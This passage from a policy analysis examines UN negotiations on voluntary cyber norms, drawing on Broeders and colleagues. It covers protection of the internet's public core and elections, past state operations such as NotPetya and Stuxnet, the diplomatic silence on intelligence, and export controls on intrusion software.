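The proposed election norm did worse, although it had support from several regions. The Netherlands, Germany, Ecuador and Pakistan wanted to protect the technical infrastructure essential to elections and referendums, and Brazil argued that this infrastructure deserved the same protection as the public core. The zero draft (United Nations, 2021) left out the norm and kept only a reference to attacks on critical infrastructure that undermine trust in political and electoral processes.

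Broeders quotes no government that opposed the election norm, so his account does not explain why it disappeared. The norm protecting the public core had open opponents and survived in a weaker form. This difference illustrates his warning that researchers who rely on published submissions may be looking where evidence is easiest to find, rather than where the answers are. States with more money and experience are more likely to put their views in writing, and some submissions may be strategic or even misleading. Support for either proposal could therefore have been much broader or narrower than it looks.

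An annex to the Chair's Summary reproduces the deleted texts of both Dutch proposals, including the name "public core". States agreed that later UN talks should consider the views recorded there.

### More precise wording from the GGE

Broeders expected the GGE to be more precise than the OEWG if it agreed on a report. Its members had all already accepted the OEWG text, so they could hardly deny that protecting the internet's core and elections mattered. The GGE's report of May 2021 largely matched his expectation on the norms, but not on international law.

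The Netherlands had wanted the guidance on norm 13(f) to cover both subjects, and the experts included electoral processes and the internet's technical infrastructure among their examples of critical infrastructure. They also recognised that this internet infrastructure can serve several states at once. On elections, the guidance clearly went further than the OEWG report. The term "electoral processes" is even broader than the Dutch wording on elections, "technical infrastructure", although a government could argue that the experts meant only voting systems, since they were listing types of infrastructure.

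The experts also noted a "worrying increase" in states' covert use of information campaigns to influence other states. In the OEWG, such campaigns had been mentioned only in the Chair's Summary, as something that concerned some states.

The experts added much less on the law. They wrote that states must not intervene in another state's internal affairs, "including by means of ICTs" (information and communications technologies), but did not say whether election interference breaks this rule or what counts as coercion. Broeders had thought that national views on the question might at least appear in an annex. The experts' governments did contribute statements on international law to a separate compendium, which the United Nations published, but these were voluntary and bound nobody else.

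Some of the GGE's more precise wording closely resembles a written proposal to the OEWG by Canada, which had no expert in the GGE. Canada had suggested listing "technical infrastructure essential to the general availability or integrity of the Internet" under norm 13(f). The GGE used the same phrase, and its caveat about sectors left off the list is nearly the same as Canada's.

This fits Broeders's prediction that the OEWG might speed up work on both subjects in the GGE, although the OEWG had left this wording out of its own agreed text. The resemblance doesn't prove that the experts copied Canada, because they may have drawn on a common source. Many governments took part in both forums, and staff from the same two UN bodies supported both.

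Neither proposal became a separate norm, and there were still eleven norms when the second OEWG adopted its final report in July 2025. The internet's core is covered only through norm 13(f), so its protection depends on what international law already forbids.

### What international law adds

Broeders and Sukumar conclude that existing law protects the core only in part. The legality of an attack depends mostly on the harm it causes within a state's territory, and attacking the core is not unlawful in itself. An attack could count as a use of force if it caused a DNS failure that led to deaths or widespread destruction. So far the internet's spare capacity has prevented anything like this. In 2013, for example, an attack on four major internet exchanges slowed traffic but did not cause major disruption, because data could take other routes.

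The rule of non-intervention is hard to apply to the internet's public core, though for a different reason than in election cases. The rule protects matters that each state decides for itself, but Broeders and Sukumar argue that no single state can claim governance of the core as its own affair. They cite several states' resistance to the 2012 telecommunications treaty and the later American decision to hand oversight of internet names and numbers to a global community of companies, engineers, NGOs and governments. Arguing that the core is a global public good therefore makes it harder to invoke non-intervention to protect it.

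An attack on the core could still violate the rule if it interfered with something that does belong to a single state. Broeders and Sukumar imagine a country that lets citizens abroad vote online and an attacker that reroutes their votes through its own networks. They argue this would be coercive intervention, because the attacker could foresee the disruption and the country could no longer be sure that nobody had tampered with the votes. Their argument seems fairly strong, but only because the target is an election.

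Another possibility is a duty of due diligence, which would require states to stop harmful operations from their own territory. The United States, Britain and New Zealand dispute that such a rule exists for cyberspace. Broeders and Sukumar also see a risk that a government responsible for the infrastructure on its soil could claim more control over it. They conclude that the value of the norm "so far is political, but not legal".

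The norm continued to gain political support. In April 2022 the United States sponsored a Declaration for the Future of the Internet, which calls on governments not to undermine the internet's essential technical infrastructure. More than 65 states have signed it. But Russia had begun to use the concept for its own purposes, arguing in a 2021 paper for the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that states must be the "guarantors" of the public core's stability and integrity and that governments should take over administering critical internet resources. Broeders and Sukumar warn that Russia and China could use the concept as a Trojan horse for state control, and they want any rules to be based on restraint.

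The OEWG's compromise offers little protection against this. A promise to "endeavour to ensure" the internet's availability fits Russia's idea of states as guarantors at least as well as it fits Broeders's original proposal. The GGE's version is safer in this respect because norm 13(f) sets out what governments should not do.

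## How far voluntary norms restrain states

Nobody enforces the eleven norms. Governments can use them to judge an operation afterwards, and a government planning one may consider how others will judge it. In *Revisiting past cyber operations in light of new cyber norms*, Broeders, de Busser, Cristiano and Tropina (2022) examined whether such judgments had become clearer. They asked how governments would respond if five operations from 2010 to 2017, all allegedly carried out by states, happened again.

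### Five operations judged again

For each operation, the four authors asked which features might violate a norm or a rule of law, what states' more recent statements add, and what legal or political obstacles remain. This method shows how far diplomatic language has developed, but not whether the norms prevented anything, because a government might go ahead with an operation that others would condemn.

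Three of the five operations did serious damage. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site spin out of control. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. NotPetya destroyed data around the world in 2017. Broeders and colleagues conclude that governments would now be more likely to cite international law and the norms in condemning all three. They argue that after the defacement of Georgian websites was condemned as a violation of sovereignty in 2020, it would be hard to call an attack on a power grid anything less.

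The comparison is weaker legally than politically. Britain joined in blaming Russia for the attack on Georgia and, according to Just Security, was at least 95 per cent sure that Russia was responsible, but it does not accept that sovereignty is a rule a state can break. None of the accusing governments published their evidence. The prediction about Stuxnet also depends on who would make the accusation. Western governments issue most public attributions, and it is hard to imagine them accusing the United States and Israel.

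The Belgacom case was an act of espionage in which British intelligence broke into Belgium's largest telecoms company and tapped communications passing through its network. The Intercept (2018) describes it as the first documented case of one EU member hacking another's critical infrastructure. The company had to replace thousands of computers, and Belgium's prime minister called the hack a "violation". Broeders and colleagues see signs in the reaction to SolarWinds, a later spying operation, that governments are losing patience with high-level espionage too. Belgium or its partners might therefore be more willing to name the culprit today. But they would struggle to use norm 13(f), which concerns damage and impaired service, because a spy listening to a network wants it to keep running.

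The dispute about coercion complicates the remaining case, Russia's interference in the 2016 US election. In their summary of the article, Broeders and colleagues do not list the election interference or Belgacom among the operations that governments would now be more likely to condemn under law and norms. They expect most of the five cases to lead at least to a public attribution. They also find that states still interpret the law too differently, and that the norms need more detail before they can serve as "lines in the sand".

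### NotPetya and the eleven norms

NotPetya shows where that detail is missing. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence hid the malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It spread automatically far beyond Ukraine and did an estimated $10 billion in damage. The 2015 norms apply very unevenly to the attack.

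| Norm | How it applies to NotPetya |
|---|---|
| (f) Not damaging critical infrastructure | Covers the Ukrainian banks, hospitals and power companies that were hit, if the accuser can show that Russia also broke international law |
| (i) Supply chains and malicious tools | Fits the hijacked update well; also embarrasses the United States, because the malware spread partly with a hacking tool stolen from its National Security Agency (NSA) |
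| (j) Reporting vulnerabilities | Raises the question of why the NSA had kept the underlying flaw in Windows to itself for years |
| (g) Protecting one's own infrastructure | Microsoft had released a fix three months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it |
| (b) Weighing the evidence | Britain and the United States waited almost eight months before they publicly blamed Russia |
| (c), (h) Acting against attacks from one's own territory | Would matter mainly if Russia blamed criminals, since it would then be expected to stop them |
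| (d) Prosecuting criminal use | Supports cases against individuals, such as the American charges against Russian officers in 2020 |
| (a), (e), (k) Stability, human rights, emergency teams | Add little |

Norm 13(f) is hard to invoke over NotPetya, though it seems the obvious choice, because an accuser has to say which legal obligation Russia violated. Governments avoided doing so. Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano found in *Limiting viral spread* (2021) that no state had formally declared NotPetya a breach of international law. Britain condemned its "indiscriminate design" and the White House called it "reckless and indiscriminate". These words echo the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks that do not distinguish between military and civilian targets, but neither government said that this law applied.

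The norm's other weakness is the word "intentionally". Much of the damage fell on companies outside Ukraine, such as the Danish shipping firm Maersk, and Russia may not have meant to hit them. Governments could argue that the norm does not cover damage they merely failed to prevent.

Kaminska and colleagues propose a new voluntary norm under which states would design their cyber operations so that they do not cause indiscriminate damage, and would review the design before launch. The law of armed conflict distinguishes weapons that are indiscriminate by nature from weapons that someone uses indiscriminately. They think this distinction does not hold for self-spreading malware, because nobody aims it after release and its design determines what it will hit. Investigators can examine the code afterwards to see whether its makers tried to limit the harm, so an accuser would not have to prove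 what a government intended.

The paper compares NotPetya with Stuxnet to show how such an examination would work. Stuxnet also spread to computers outside its target, but its destructive part ran only on equipment set up like that at Natanz, so it would do much better under the proposed norm. This distinction makes the norm workable, but it could also make it hard to get states to accept it. Russia would see a rule that condemns its own best-known operation and largely excuses the American and Israeli one, and Iran would note that precisely targeted sabotage remains acceptable.

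Some states worried about the same problem. Early drafts of the first OEWG's report listed growing automation in cyber operations as a specific concern, with support from Brazil, Ecuador and the Netherlands. That concern was dropped from the consensus text and appeared in the Chair's Summary instead.

### The problem of holding back alone

Even when a norm is precise, a government cannot be sure its rivals will observe it. Suppose two rivals can each break into the other's networks. Both would be safer if neither did, but each could gain by attacking while the other held back, and each would be worst off if it alone held back. Both therefore have a reason to keep attacking. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In this situation, a government may see keeping a non-binding pledge as a disadvantage.

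Arms control treaties reduce the problem by allowing inspections. Inspectors can count missiles, but a cyber capability consists largely of code and knowledge of flaws in other people's software. A government that showed these to an inspector would risk making them useless, because the software's maker could then learn of the flaws and fix them.

Broeders answered the national security objection in a 2017 article, *Aligning the international protection of ‘the public core of the internet’*, by arguing that leaving shared infrastructure unprotected is also a security risk. His inaugural lecture at Leiden, *Addressing the elephant in the room* (Broeders, 2023), makes this argument most concretely. Intelligence agencies find, buy and steal vulnerabilities in software that their own citizens and companies use. When an agency keeps a vulnerability secret so that it can exploit it, other states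 and criminals may find and use the same one.

An agency has reason to hold back whatever its rivals do, because restraint also makes its own country safer. The NSA's stolen tool is good evidence of this. North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, and Russia used it in NotPetya a month later. American officials have sometimes assumed that certain capabilities would remain theirs alone, an idea known as "nobody but us". Broeders calls this wishful thinking in the longer term.

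The reply is weaker when the attacker does not share the target's risk. A government that sabotages one foreign power station with custom-made code puts little of its own infrastructure at risk. Countries also differ in how much they depend on the internet, and Broeders has argued that Russia has less at stake than China. NotPetya hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. That supports the view that reckless attacks hurt the attacker, but also shows that the risk did not stop Russia.

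The Dutch government, the main sponsor of the norm on the public core of the internet, did not promise to leave the core alone. ORF's *Defining the protection of ‘the public core of the internet’* (2017), a brief from an Indian think tank, quotes that year's Dutch cyber strategy, which calls it necessary "to exercise restraint when engaging in activities" that can affect the core. This wording implies that some such activities will continue.

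### What diplomats leave out

Intelligence agencies carry out most of those activities, and Broeders made this the subject of his lecture. He listed five well-known operations that intelligence agencies had allegedly carried out, including Stuxnet, NotPetya and SolarWinds. Yet the consensus reports of the GGE and the OEWG never mention espionage or intelligence, and diplomats often explicitly exclude the subject. Broeders could observe this first-hand as an academic adviser in the Dutch delegation to both forums from 2019 to 2021.

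The silence rests on an old understanding among states that they will tolerate spying by each other. Nearly all of them make foreign spying a crime at home, and governments prosecute it in their own courts, but international law has no general ban on it. When hackers stole the personal files of millions of American officials in 2015, the US director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said that one had to "kind of salute the Chinese for what they did" and that the United States would have done the same if it could.

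Broeders objects that "intelligence" now covers much more than collecting secrets. In *Shades of Grey*, Broeders and Kavanagh (2023) separate espionage from covert action, which includes sabotage, subversion and attempts to influence politics. Scholars disagree over whether covert action counts as intelligence. As long as diplomats avoid discussing intelligence, agencies that sabotage computers benefit from the tolerance that states developed for espionage.

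Digital technology has also made spying more dangerous, according to the lecture. Agencies can steal data and spread disinformation on a far larger scale, and they break in through widely used commercial products. Less skilled attackers soon get hold of their tools. The agencies' intentions are also harder to read, because spying and sabotage both begin with an intruder gaining access to a network and moving through it. Defenders often learn only at the end whether the intruder meant to copy files or destroy them. A government that finds foreign hackers in its power grid may therefore assume they are planning sabotage.

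Broeders thinks the silence mainly serves large states, which do most of this and like to keep their freedom of action. If smaller states never object, the practice of the United States, Russia, China and North Korea will become the norm. He wants governments to discuss which practices are legitimate, considering their scale, targets and risk of unintended harm. He expects these talks to start in small groups of like-minded states. In a later article, *Cyber Intelligence and International Security*, he calls the possible results "guardrails".

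The interests of large states are not the only reason for the silence. Small states also spy, and Dutch media reported in 2018 that the Netherlands' intelligence service had broken into a Russian hacking group's network and warned the Americans about what it saw. Good intelligence can also prevent wars that start from misjudgment, and one expert at the workshop behind *Shades of Grey* argued that it contributes to stability. If governments agreed on a list of illegitimate practices, agencies could also treat anything not on it as permitted.

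The best example of a large state breaking the silence is the United States. The Obama administration declared that political espionage was legitimate but that stealing business secrets was not, and in September 2015 China's president, Xi Jinping, promised not to support such theft. The American security firm FireEye saw fewer Chinese intrusions in the following months, but the decline had begun in 2014, and in 2018 American officials accused China of breaking its promise. The United States had also threatened sanctions shortly before Xi made the promise, so it is hard to say how much the norm itself contributed. Still, the two governments had agreed on what the accusation was about, which the UN talks have not achieved for any kind of spying.

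### Networks and tools with more than one use

Even if diplomats did discuss intelligence, they would struggle to decide what to prohibit, because spies and civilians use the same technology. Export control officials call it "dual-use". The routers that carried Belgian phone calls, for example, also gave British intelligence access to those calls. This is why the proposed norm on the public core bans only intentional and substantial damage, which few states want to cause.

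Governments met a similar difficulty when they tried to control hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states, including the United States and Russia but not China, that coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013, after reports that European firms had sold surveillance software to repressive governments, its members added controls related to "intrusion software". They defined this as software that evades a device's defences to extract or change data, or to make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The controls covered the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

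Security researchers objected because they need the same knowledge. Someone who discovers a flaw often has to show how an attacker would exploit it before the manufacturer takes it seriously. Under a strict reading, a researcher who sent this proof to a company abroad might have needed an export licence. That would have discouraged vulnerability reporting, which governments had just endorsed in norm 13(j). After strong criticism of its draft rules in 2015, the United States went back to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

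The members started with what a tool does and then had to add what people use it for. The proposed norm on the public core also relies on purpose, through the word "intentionally". Relying on purpose protects legitimate work, but it gives a dishonest government or exporter an excuse that outsiders find hard to disprove. The design test that Kaminska and colleagues suggest would avoid some of this difficulty for destructive malware, but it could not distinguish a researcher's demonstration from a spy's first step into a network.

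The Wassenaar Arrangement is voluntary and has no treaty behind it, but it has some force because members write its lists into national law and can punish companies that ignore them. It restricts what firms sell abroad, not what the members' own intelligence agencies do. Other technologies may also be governed informally, since Sukumar and colleagues see early signs of this with autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence.

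### The norms after ten years

The UN talks arguably reached their high point in 2015. States have not added a norm since, and their later reports mostly explain or repeat the existing ones. Russia endorsed the norms in 2015 but attacked Ukraine's power grid again in 2016 and 2022. The norms also give limited guidance to governments that want to comply. The Berlin think tank interface considers them too ambiguous to guide the people who carry out state cyber operations, and instead proposes seven "red flags" with thresholds illustrated by past incidents.

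The case for the later talks rests more on practical work. In 2024 the second OEWG opened a directory of contact points that governments can use to reach the responsible officials in another country during an incident. More than 100 states have joined. A quick call could help when defenders can't tell spying from preparations for sabotage, or when criminals have routed an attack through a third country. It will help less if the intruder is the other state's intelligence service, because the official who answers is unlikely to admit it.

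Capacity-building can reduce harm without restraining anyone, because attacks do less damage to better-protected networks, whatever the attacker has promised. It may also strengthen the norms over time. A country that cannot detect an intrusion or trace its source has to rely on the United States or another cyber power to identify the attacker. If more countries could investigate for themselves, accusations would no longer come mainly from one camp.

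The norms also give governments a shared vocabulary for accusing violators. Broeders and Kavanagh wrote that states rarely connect operations explicitly to the specific norms they may have breached, which is more accurate than Broeders's claim in his lecture a few months earlier that states never do. In September 2022 the White House accused Iran of disregarding the norm against damaging critical infrastructure when it attacked Albanian government networks. In May 2025, after the Czech Republic blamed China for hacking its foreign ministry, the European Union called on China to observe the UN norms, including those on critical infrastructure.

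The Czech case involved spying, so the EU was applying the norms to something the diplomats who wrote them had avoided discussing. This is roughly the change that Broeders and colleagues expected in 2022, when they wrote that states were becoming less tolerant of espionage. The EU's use of the norms does not show that the accused governments behave differently as a result. If a government called off an operation because of a norm, outsiders would probably never hear of it, but they often hear about operations that go ahead. The public record may therefore make the norms look weaker than they are, though nobody can say by how much.
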